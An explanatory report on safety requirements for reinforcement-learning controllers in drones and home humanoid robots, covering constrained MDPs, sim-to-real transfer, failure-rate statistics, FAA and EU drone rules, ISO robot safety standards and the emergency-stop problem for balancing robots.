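# Safety requirements for reinforcement learning in household robots and drones, and how to assess constraint-based methods against them

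## How learned controllers run drones and home robots, and what a safety constraint is

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions, receiving a numerical score for the results, and adjusting itself to raise that score. Robotics laboratories use it to fly small drones, and at least two makers of humanoid home robots use it to make their machines walk. RL is appealing because nobody has to specify by hand how a leg should move on every kind of floor. But training optimises only the score, so a machine that scores well may still hit a lamp, a pet or a person.

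Safe reinforcement learning is the subfield that deals with this problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the subfield's goal as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and in use. A constraint here is a mathematical condition that an engineer specifies before training. The term covers several different kinds of condition, and a controller can satisfy one while violating another.

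### A drone that learns to hover

The Crazyflie Brushless is a research quadcopter that weighs 44 grams with its propeller guards on. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of the drone and a controller trained to fly to a target point and stay there. This set-up contains all the basic parts of reinforcement learning.

The state describes the drone at one instant, using 17 numbers for its position, velocity, orientation, rate of rotation and the speeds of its four motors. The action is the controller's output, here four motor commands between 0 and 1. The policy is the learned function that turns what the machine senses into its next action. Gräfe and colleagues used a small neural network for theirs, with four hidden layers of 32 neurons. The machine can usually sense only part of its state. The Crazyflie drone cannot measure its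 motor speeds, so the network also receives recent measurements and actions as a substitute.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until time runs out or something goes wrong. In the hovering task, an episode ended early if the drone exceeded 10 metres per second or spun faster than 30 radians per second. The reward is the score for each step. The drone could earn up to 1 point for being close to its target and up to 0.37 more for slow, level and smooth flight. A failure subtracted 300 points, which cancelled the reward from about 220 perfect steps. The researchers chose these values, and different ones could have produced a more cautious or a riskier policy.

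They trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for such work, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO alternates between two activities. It runs the current policy in many copies of the environment and records what happens; then it changes the policy so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable, and the others less. The quantity it maximises is

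$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

where $A_t$ estimates how much better than expected the action at step $t$ was, and $r_t$ is the probability of that action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the algorithm gains nothing by pushing a good action's ratio above 1.2 or a bad one's below 0.8, which keeps each update small. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. The clipping restrains how far the policy moves in one update. It does not restrain the drone, and a policy from plain PPO is only as safe as the reward happens to make it.

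### The layers below and above the policy

The Crazyflie network sends commands straight to the motors. More often, a policy sets a target and a conventional controller tracks it. This is typically a PID controller, which computes a correction from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change (a PD controller leaves out the sum). Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone policy that issues velocity commands 100 times a second, and policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, that issue joint positions 50 times a second. Low-level controllers track these velocities and positions. In the racing drones of *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the policy sets thrust and turning rates 50 times a second, and a PID controller running 500 times a second tracks the turning rates.

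A drone may fly faster than 2 metres per second even if its policy never asks for more than that, because the motion also depends on how a low-level controller responds to the policy's commands. *AcroRL* (2026) describes policies that flip a quadcopter upside down and back using propellers that can reverse their thrust. These policies had learned to choose outputs that exploited the low-level controller's reactions, rather than outputs that served as targets for the drone to reach. Even when a command does represent what the drone should do, it can be carried out inaccurately. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), the PX4 autopilot, a widely used flight controller, converts the thrust that the policy requests into a throttle setting, and the researchers needed a precise mapping between the two to keep the real drone close to the simulated one. Evidence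 about a policy is therefore evidence about the policy together with its low-level controller, and retuning that controller changes the system that was tested.

Household robots have more layers on top of the RL controller. In *redwood mobility*, 1X, which makes the NEO home humanoid, describes a walking controller that takes directions from either a human teleoperator or Redwood, an AI model that works from camera images. A separate model, which 1X trained on human movement, turns a coarse command, such as a joystick direction, into a path for the whole body, and the RL controller follows that path while keeping the robot upright. On its sales page, 1X also offers remote supervision by one of its staff for chores that NEO has not learned.

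A constraint applies only to the control layer where the engineer placed it. For example, a walking policy can satisfy a strict limit on falls while Redwood, or the person wearing the headset, steers a robot holding a pan towards a toddler.

### Training in simulation and the sim-to-real gap

Learning by trial and error involves many failures, so nearly all of this training takes place in simulation. 1X says that training a two-legged robot to stand and follow walking directions takes under an hour on a desktop graphics processor. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, from another humanoid maker, Figure, describes thousands of virtual robots that accumulate years of experience in a few hours.

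The simulator only approximates reality, and a policy may come to depend on the simulator's errors. The standard remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated machine slightly different physics so that the policy has to cope with all of them. Gräfe and colleagues varied the drone's mass by up to 10%, its inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20%, and its centre of gravity by up to a centimetre. They then flew the policies on the real drone without further training and measured how far it hovered from its target.

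| Controller | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|
| Learned, no randomisation | 285 mm |
| Learned, half the ranges | 100 mm |
| Learned, full ranges | 43 mm |
| Learned, one and a half times the ranges | 71 mm |
| Stock PID controller | 28 mm |

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and on the real machine. Randomisation narrowed it here by a factor of more than six, but beyond a certain point, more randomisation made the policy too cautious to be precise. Even the worst of these policies kept the drone level. The error was mostly in height, so a policy that kept the drone 20 centimetres below the ceiling in simulation could let it touch the ceiling in a real room.

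A policy's flying performance and its safety can also transfer differently between simulators. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) describes a policy trained with safety constraints in one simulator and moved to a second, more detailed one with the PX4 autopilot in the loop. Over 100 trajectories, velocity tracking differed by 13.2% between the simulators, which the paper considers close agreement. Yet the drone intruded as far as 97.1 millimetres into an obstacle. The paper suggests training with enlarged obstacles, which is sensible but assumes that someone has measured how much safety is lost in the transfer.

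Randomisation covers only the conditions that engineers thought to vary. For the G1, Mestres and colleagues varied pushes, floor friction, the centre of mass and joint sensor errors. Their list is a first approximation of the operating envelope, the range of conditions for which safe behaviour has been shown. The envelope does not include hazards such as loose rugs or cats unless engineers add them to the randomisation.

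### Which machines use learned control

The best evidence on home robots comes from their makers. 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025) dates NEO's reinforcement-learning (RL) controller to June 2025 and reports that it enables the robot to walk, sit, kneel and climb stairs. Figure reports that its Figure 02 robot learned to walk through RL in simulation. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a network that controls the whole body and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The network was trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and with RL in simulation. These accounts are promotional, but the companies are well placed to know how they built their own controllers. 1X's description of the training covers rewards and reference motions but mentions no separate limit on unsafe behaviour.

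Such machines have begun to reach homes. In a July 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq, a product-liability litigator reports that Figure placed its newer Figure 03 in homes for testing in late 2025 and that 1X sells NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. The litigator also reports that a human teleoperator supplements NEO for 30 to 40% of its operation, but this figure is second-hand and calls for caution. The article lists the Unitree R1, at $4,900, and Tesla's Optimus without describing how either is controlled. Mestres and colleagues ran their own policies on a Unitree G1, which shows that a learned controller can run on the hardware but not what controller Unitree ships.

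The drones with learned controllers described so far are research aircraft: Crazyflies, racing quadcopters and laboratory machines running PX4. They show that learned flight control works on real hardware, but they are not evidence about the software in consumer camera drones.

### Costs, cost limits and four forms of constraint

The hovering drone's only protection against crashing was the 300-point penalty inside its reward. Constraint-based methods take the danger out of the reward and count it separately. A cost is a number that the machine incurs when it does something unsafe, and a cost limit is the most it may incur. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999:

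$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for each } i$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward $r$ among those that keep the expected total of each cost $c_i$ within its limit $d_i$. The state and action at step $t$ are $s_t$ and $a_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

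To use the formula, someone has to define "unsafe" in measurable quantities. Mestres and colleagues treated a walking G1 as safe while its body stayed at least 0.67 metres above the ground, leaned no more than about 20 degrees sideways or 29 degrees forwards or backwards, and kept its centre of pressure within the area spanned by its feet. These quantities all describe the robot's own posture, so a person standing in its way doesn't change them.

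A penalty in the reward can sometimes work as well as a constraint. When Mestres and colleagues trained the G1 to squat, ordinary PPO with a well-chosen safety penalty was about as safe as their constrained method. But the right penalty depended heavily on the task, and they saw no way to know it beforehand. Engineers don't have to guess a cost limit in this way, because it is in the same units as the safety requirement, such as unsafe steps per flight. The guarantee a limit provides depends on its form.

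The CMDP above limits **average cost**, and most algorithms enforce this form of constraint, for instance by increasing the penalty on cost while the limit is exceeded. For example, a drone might fly 10-second episodes at 100 steps a second, with an undiscounted cost of 1 for every step too close to an obstacle and an average limit of 1 per episode. One policy gets too close for a single step in every episode. Another flies 999 clean episodes and spends every step of the thousandth too close. Both have an average cost of exactly 1 and pass, but their violation rates, the share of episodes with at least one breach, are 100% and 0.1%. Discounting adds a further distortion. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision on the last of the 1,000 steps counts about 1/23,000 as much as one on the first.

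**Probability per episode.** A chance constraint requires the whole episode to stay safe with at least a stated probability:

$$\Pr(s_t \text{ is safe for every } t) \ge 1-\delta$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, the drone that strays in one episode out of a thousand satisfies the chance constraint, and the one that strays in every episode violates it. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that average below $\delta$ also satisfies the chance constraint. A policy can satisfy the chance constraint without meeting this limit on the average, as the drone with one terrible episode shows, so the stricter limit may rule out acceptable policies. Mestres and colleagues nonetheless trained with this kind of average cost, because a direct pass-or-fail signal for each episode tended to stall learning.

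A constraint on **every moment** must hold at each step, not just on average or with rare exceptions. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a drone that must stay between a minimum and a maximum altitude, and a robot arm whose torque must never exceed what its motors can bear. Engineers usually enforce such limits with a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, no controller can guarantee that the limits will hold, so any such guarantee must assume a bound on the disturbance.

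A limit can apply **during training as well as after it**, and this requirement can be combined with any of the other three. An algorithm may produce a safe final policy after going through thousands of unsafe ones. That hardly matters if the crashes are simulated, but it matters a great deal if a real robot is still learning in someone's kitchen. "Safe throughout training" means only that every intermediate policy met the chosen limit, and if that limit is an average, some breaches are still allowed.

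### From episodes to hours

Engineers in functional safety, the discipline that sets how reliably a protective function must work, often count dangerous failures per hour. Papers on reinforcement learning tend to report violations per episode, and a low rate per episode can be a high rate per hour. An hour contains 360 episodes of 10 seconds. If use resembles the test episodes, a policy that breaches its limit in 1% of them will do so in 3.6 episodes per hour on average. To reduce that to one such episode in 10,000 hours, the probability per episode must fall to about 1 in 3.6 million.

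Demonstrating so low a rate by testing is harder still. Suppose a machine fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial. The probability of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this equals 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a system that completes n trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning* repeated 10 of its 100 simulated test cases on a real quadcopter and recorded no intrusion into any obstacle. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26% by the exact formula, or 30% by the rule of three.

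The same reasoning works for hours if failures arrive at a constant rate: $t$ hours without a failure support a rate of no more than about $3/t$ per hour. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which is nearly three and a half years for one machine running day and night, or 300 hours each for a fleet of a hundred. A simulator can supply the hours quickly, but the bound then applies to the simulated machine, and the sim-to-real gap needs a separate argument.

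The bound also holds only for the controller version that was tested, and only in conditions like those of the trials. 1X promises on its sales page that NEO will become more capable over time. Each new version starts again from $n = 0$, unless the maker can show that the change does not affect the tested behaviour.

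## What laws and standards require of drones and household robots

Engineers can invent a cost limit or take one from a law or a technical standard. Committees of experts write technical standards, and companies can generally choose whether to follow them. However, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US automation trade association A3, told a Korean conference that companies have to comply once a customer or regulator demands certification, as ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports.

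Laws set most of the important numerical requirements for drones, and standards set most of those for home robots. The two standards that deal most directly with machines like NEO were still drafts in June 2026.

### How hard a drone may hit someone in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small drones under Part 107 of its rules. A 2021 amendment, FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), permits routine flight over people under certain conditions. The current text of those conditions, in eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), sorts drones into four categories:

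- Category 1 drones weigh at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams), including everything attached to them.
- Category 2 drones may be heavier, but must not cause an injury as severe as a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds of kinetic energy.
- Category 3 raises that figure to 25 foot-pounds and restricts where the drone may fly. It must stay away from open-air crowds. Outside closed sites where people know about the flights, it must not hover over anyone who is neither taking part nor under cover.
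- Category 4 drones need an airworthiness certificate, as larger aircraft do.

The first three categories also ban exposed rotating parts that would cut skin.

An engineer cannot put foot-pounds into a flight controller, but can convert them into a speed. Eleven foot-pounds is 14.9 joules. If a rigid drone of mass $m$ transfers all its kinetic energy $E$ to the person it hits, then $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and for a drone of 0.9 kilograms

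$$v = \sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 14.9}{0.9}} \approx 5.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

The Category 3 figure gives 8.7 metres per second for the same drone. The 44-gram Crazyflie has only 2.2 joules of kinetic energy at 10 metres per second, the speed at which its training episodes ended.

Writing a speed limit of 5.8 metres per second into the policy helps only while the drone is under control. A falling object reaches that speed after 1.7 metres, ignoring air resistance, so if a motor fails two metres above someone's head, the drone will exceed the limit even if the policy had kept it well below that speed. The designer has to deal with the fall by other means, such as a lighter frame or a body that crumples. The FAA allows for this because it limits injury, so a soft drone may carry more than 15 joules if its maker can show that it injures people less than the rigid object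 would.

To show that a drone meets the FAA's injury limit, its maker submits a method based on test, analysis or inspection. Once the FAA has accepted the method, the maker declares that the drone complies and has no safety defects. The maker must also notify the public and the FAA of defects it discovers later, and the FAA can withdraw its acceptance. None of these provisions mentions software or learning. They also set no numerical limit on how often a drone may hit people. The closest requirement is that makers report any defect that takes a Category 2 drone beyond "a low probability of casualty". A drone with a learned controller that crashes often could pass the injury test, although its maker would struggle to declare it free of safety defects.

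### Right of way beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in view. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, such as parcel deliveries. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, sets out its most disputed provision. Drones would have the right of way over crewed aircraft, except in four situations:

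- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position by ADS-B Out, the standard aviation transmitter, or by another approved device;
- the encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
- the encounter takes place over an area in the proposal's highest class of population density.

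The proposal also requires drones to detect and avoid other aircraft, which means sensing them and steering clear.

AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the first-round comments on the proposed rule for drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) concerned right of way. The FAA took further comments on right of way until 11 February 2026. The rule was still under White House review on 3 December 2026. AVweb reports that the review began on 10 July and that the law requires a final rule by 7 December.

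If the provision remains, the safe action in an encounter will depend on facts outside the drone's own state, such as the other aircraft's transmitter and the class of airspace. A policy could avoid needing these facts by giving way to everything. If it uses its priority instead, it needs all of them, and a wrong entry in an airspace map would matter as much as a flaw in the network. It would also rely on a crewed aircraft, perhaps one with no transmitter, to see a small drone and move out of its way.

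### European limits on mass, height and accident rate

Two European Union regulations create an "open" category of drone flights that need no prior authorisation. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947 governs the flights, and Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945 governs the drones themselves. Drones in the open category must weigh less than 25 kilograms, fly no higher than 120 metres above the ground and normally stay within the pilot's sight.

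Within the open category, class labels set tighter limits. A C0 drone weighs less than 250 grams and flies no faster than 19 metres per second. A C1 drone has the same speed limit and must either weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a human head when it hits at terminal velocity. The mass option is much more lenient, because a drone just under 900 grams carries about 160 joules at 19 metres per second. Pilots may fly C0 drones over bystanders but not over crowds, and must avoid flying C1 drones over bystanders. A C2 drone, which weighs less than 4 kilograms, must stay at least 30 metres from bystanders, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode limited to 3 metres per second.

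These limits suit constraint-based control well. A drone can measure height, speed and distance, and each limit applies at every moment, so keeping the average over episodes within the limit would not be enough. The open category excludes autonomous flights, which the regulation defines as flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, so a learned policy is acceptable as long as a person can take over.

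Riskier flights need an authorisation, and operators usually seek one through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). An international group of aviation authorities, JARUS, developed this method, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as a way of complying with the law. SORA aims for no more than one death among uninvolved people on the ground per million flight hours. The operator works back from that target to how often the drone may go out of control. Suppose that one loss of control in a hundred ends with the drone hitting somebody, and that every such hit is fatal. Then

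$$\text{deaths per hour} = \text{losses of control per hour} \times 0.01 \le 10^{-6}$$

and the drone may lose control at most once in 10,000 hours. SORA sorts operations into six assurance levels. In version 2.5 they correspond to rates from one loss of control in 10 hours, for flights that endanger almost nobody, to one in a million hours.

Unlike the speed and height limits, the SORA target is an average, so it has the same form as the cost limit in a constrained Markov decision process. But the target is so low, at one loss of control in 10,000 hours, that a training algorithm estimating costs from a few thousand short episodes per update will nearly always measure zero.

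EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, describes how an applicant should define the conditions in which a model will operate, manage the training data and show that the model performs well on data it has not seen. This non-binding guidance covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled ones, but leaves reinforcement learning to later work. Much of the advice does not carry over easily to reinforcement learning, because a policy that learns by trial and error generates its own training data.

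Most of these requirements do not apply to a drone flown only indoors. The FAA does not regulate indoor flight, and EASA's guidance places it outside the EU's operating rules. The main standard for home robots excludes flying machines. The maker of an indoor drone must still comply with general product-safety law, but that law sets no limits on impact energy or approach distance that an engineer could turn into a constraint.

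### The standard for robots in homes

The current edition of ISO 13482, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people (ISO, 2014). A humanoid that tidies a kitchen counts as a mobile servant robot.

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) has clauses on many ways a home robot can hurt someone, including battery charging, the robot's shape, unstable motion, navigation errors, people who fail to notice the robot, and "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". Another chapter covers the control functions meant to prevent such harm, including stopping, speed control, force control and stability control.

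ISO put a new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), to a vote of its members in August 2024 and registered the final draft in July 2025. In June 2026 ISO still listed that draft as awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained in force. The 2024 draft drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity and riding in lifts. It excludes toys, flying robots and anything faster than 20 kilometres an hour, and limits its scope "primarily to human safety".

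The draft's definitions contain no numerical limits. They describe a hazardous speed or force as one that "creates an unacceptable risk", and allowed contact as whatever contact the manufacturer permits. The manufacturer therefore has to set the numbers through its own risk assessment, which the next section covers. This flexibility is reasonable in a standard that covers everything from a wheeled tray to a walking humanoid. But two companies can both claim conformity with quite different speed limits, so readers can learn little about a policy from the claim that it "complies with ISO 13482" until the company publishes the limits it chose.

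The draft's clause on autonomous decisions has the same structure as most of the others. The designer first makes the robot inherently safe, then adds protective measures, then warns the user about the remaining risk, and verifies the result. For a robot with a learned policy, inherent safety might mean motors too weak to crush a hand, and a protective measure might be a safety filter. Training with a cost limit is harder to classify because it makes bad decisions rarer without weakening the robot or adding anything that would catch a bad decision.

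### Contact forces and the people they were measured on

Safety standards for factory robots include numerical limits that those for home robots lack. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, added new robot classes with corresponding safety requirements and test methods, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. It also incorporated the contact limits that ISO had published in 2016 as a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066. When a robot traps part of the body, the maximum force is 65 newtons on the face and 140 on the chest or hand. If the person can recoil, the limits double, except those for the head.

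These forces also convert into speeds. ISO/TS 15066 treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness $k$ of 25,000 newtons per metre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms. Suppose that a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms hits it. The two masses combine into a reduced mass $\mu$ of about 3.6 kilograms, and the 280-newton limit for a brief impact gives

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}} = \frac{280}{\sqrt{3.6 \times 25{,}000}} \approx 0.93 \text{ metres per second}$$

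The energy in such an impact is about 1.6 joules, roughly a tenth of what the FAA allows a Category 2 drone to deliver. The two limits differ because they address different risks. ISO based its limits on the point at which contact begins to hurt, since a factory worker may touch the robot every day. The FAA was limiting the injury from a rare accident. A home robot will touch people often, so the ISO figure is the better starting point.

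The limits are only a starting point, because they describe healthy adults of working age. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that later editions of ISO 13482 might supply fuller data for children, elderly people and pregnant women. Ten years later, the draft still has a footnote telling designers to consider whether the numbers in two of the standards it relies on suit "elderly people and children". A policy that only just meets the chest limit would exceed the lower limit a toddler needs, which no standard discussed here supplies.

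### How reliable a protective function must be

A limit is useful only if the part that enforces it works. Functional safety assigns each protective function, such as stopping the robot when someone comes too close, a required performance level from a to e. The levels come from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machinery of all kinds, and each corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to at most one in |
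|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

Slides from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, show how an engineer chooses the level based on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. Irreversible harm, frequent exposure and little chance of escape together lead to level e. The new ISO 13482 calls for similar judgements, and one of its annexes sets binding requirements for the performance of safety functions.

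Engineers can calculate hardware failure rates from component data. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite an example from Siemens, their employer. An emergency-stop button and its wiring contribute about 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the safety computer contributes another 5. Both rates are well within the limit for level e.

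Software does not wear out, so ISO 13849-1 regulates how engineers develop it, through written specifications, reviews and tests. Neural networks also fit this process badly, because nobody specifies what each weight should do and failures come from situations that training did not cover. Engineers can avoid the problem by using only conventional, certified components for protective functions. That works for a wheeled robot, which can simply stop, but a two-legged robot may need the network to stop safely.

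### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall on someone

The emergency stop button on a factory machine cuts the power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 stops the machine under power and then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. ISO 13850 accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine without power cannot start moving again by mistake.

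A humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps adjusting its joints. It can therefore fall after either a Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, or a Category 1 stop, which halts the robot before cutting power. If the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram robot, about the weight of a Unitree G1, drops by half a metre, the fall releases 35 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 172 joules. That is more than eleven times the FAA's Category 2 figure for drones. A person under the robot would absorb only part of that energy, but the person most likely to be next to it in an emergency is the one who pressed the stop button.

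Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machinery standards assume that a machine without power is safe. To find where certification stops being possible, they built a work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres around a G1 that picked up and put down small cubes. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated computer sent a stop command over a protected wireless link, and the robot was to come to a balanced standstill. It was to do the same if the link failed. Established methods could assess everything up to the moment the command left the safety computer. The command then passed through an ordinary onboard computer to the robot's balancing controller, and neither had a certifiable failure rate.

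The standstill does not fit neatly into the stop categories either. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to Category 1, but note that the classification depends on whether and when the robot loses power. If it stays powered and balanced indefinitely, it looks more like Category 2, which ISO 13850 does not accept for an emergency stop. A robot could comply by sitting or kneeling before it switches itself off, and 1X reports that NEO can do both. But this takes time, and it does not help if the emergency is a fault in the controller that performs the movement.

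Even a working controller cannot stop from every position. A robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first, and a robot that is already tipping over may have no good option left. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, made this precise. They start with a fallback policy that tries to bring the robot to a stable stance with both feet on the ground. For any state $x$ in which someone might press the button, they define

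$$V_{\text{stop}}(x) = \Pr(\text{the robot reaches the stable stance in time, and stays safe on the way} \mid x)$$

A state counts as stoppable if this probability is at least a threshold $\alpha$. The researchers replayed states from a real robot's logs in simulation, triggered the fallback in each, and trained a neural network to predict which stops would succeed. The robot can then stop before it enters a state from which stopping would fail. The researchers ran the monitor on a real G1, for a known task in a known environment.

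Their definition is a chance constraint on the stop, which is the right form for this requirement, but the probabilities are still far too low. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.99, that every stop succeeds with exactly that probability, and that the robot needs to stop once a day. It then fails to stop safely about once in 2,400 hours, which is worse than performance level a. To reach level d at the same rate of use, no more than about one stop in 42,000 could fail. The comparison is rough because performance levels are based on faults in a protective system, not unlucky states of a robot, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of several hundred times.

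A robot also needs room to stop. Under ISO 13855, the distance at which a sensor must detect an approaching person is a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second multiplied by the machine's stopping time, plus an allowance for reaching. If a humanoid needs one second to finish its step and settle, it must detect people at least 1.6 metres away. A light curtain can keep that distance in a factory cell, but in a galley kitchen people would be closer than that so often that the robot would hardly ever move. A home robot therefore has to be safe at close range as well, and the contact limits matter more than the stop button.

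### The planned standard for balancing robots

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. BSI, the British standards body, explains that none of the older standards adequately covers these robots. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not apply to industrial sites.

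The work began in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, ZDNet Korea reports, with publication planned for about May 2028. In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, an early stage at which experts are still commenting. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, according to its abstract. The abstract explicitly excludes household robots and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for them.

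The first standard written to address robots falling over will cover industrial robots but not home robots, which are the most likely to fall on a child. ISO 13482 does have clauses on power failure and on instability while travelling, carrying loads or colliding, and home-robot makers could borrow methods from the industrial standard once it exists. Until then, 1X and Figure are selling or testing humanoids in homes under rules that ISO wrote mainly for other machines.

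*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), by the IEEE Humanoid Study Group, has a chapter on stability. The group wants new tests for stability and for how a robot behaves when it falls, according to Prather in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*. The study is a plan for future standards and sets no limits. The Russian news article *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes a new international standard that tests how well walking robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. That standard measures performance, so a robot could do very well on the stairs test and still have no safe way to stop halfway up.

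China may adopt binding rules sooner, though on a different subject. In December 2026 its industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The robots would have to identify themselves as robots, limit emotional companionship and obtain explicit confirmation before intimate physical contact. The contact rule is a kind of safety constraint, but the article mentions no limits on force, speed or falls.

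### The EU Machinery Regulation and behaviour that changes

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, comes closest to a binding law on learned control. Under its corrected text, it replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sets out essential safety requirements in general terms, and manufacturers usually meet them by following standards. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex for this purpose, which maps the standard's clauses onto the regulation.

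Two of the regulation's general requirements are directly relevant to balancing robots. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process without creating additional risks, and a loss of power must not lead to a dangerous situation. A humanoid that falls on someone when its emergency stop is pressed would seem to violate both, regardless of what ISO 13850 permits.

The regulation also has requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some degree of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe. The requirement to stay within the task and movement space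 is a constraint that applies at every moment, and a safety filter is the obvious way to meet it.

If a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone and an independent body must assess it. Whether a home humanoid needs this assessment therefore depends on whether its behaviour counts as self-evolving and whether its machine learning counts as performing a safety function.

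One question is whether a policy that the maker trains in simulation and freezes before sale counts as self-evolving, a term the regulation does not define. On a narrow reading, only a robot that keeps learning after sale evolves. On a broader reading, the policy's behaviour evolved during training and evolves further with each new version the maker installs. The other question is whether balancing is a safety function. Fraunhofer IPA's slides list stability control for two-legged robots among the protective measures that ISO 13849 covers. The emergency-stop problem also suggests that it is, because if the robot must balance to stop safely, the balancing policy is part of the stop. A maker needs an outside assessment of its walking policy if it accepts both the broader reading and the view that balancing is a safety function, but may not need one if it rejects either.

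The regulation may not cover some household robots, because it excludes household appliances that EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment already covers. A humanoid with Wi-Fi that washes dishes is arguably a household appliance, although the exclusion was almost certainly written for conventional appliances such as dishwashers.

### The requirements side by side

Only the Machinery Regulation and EASA's guidance specifically address learned control, and neither was written for reinforcement learning. ISO 13482 covers wrong autonomous decisions regardless of how the robot makes them. The other laws and standards regulate the machine's physical behaviour or the reliability of its protective functions, and a learned controller has to meet the same numerical requirements as any other.

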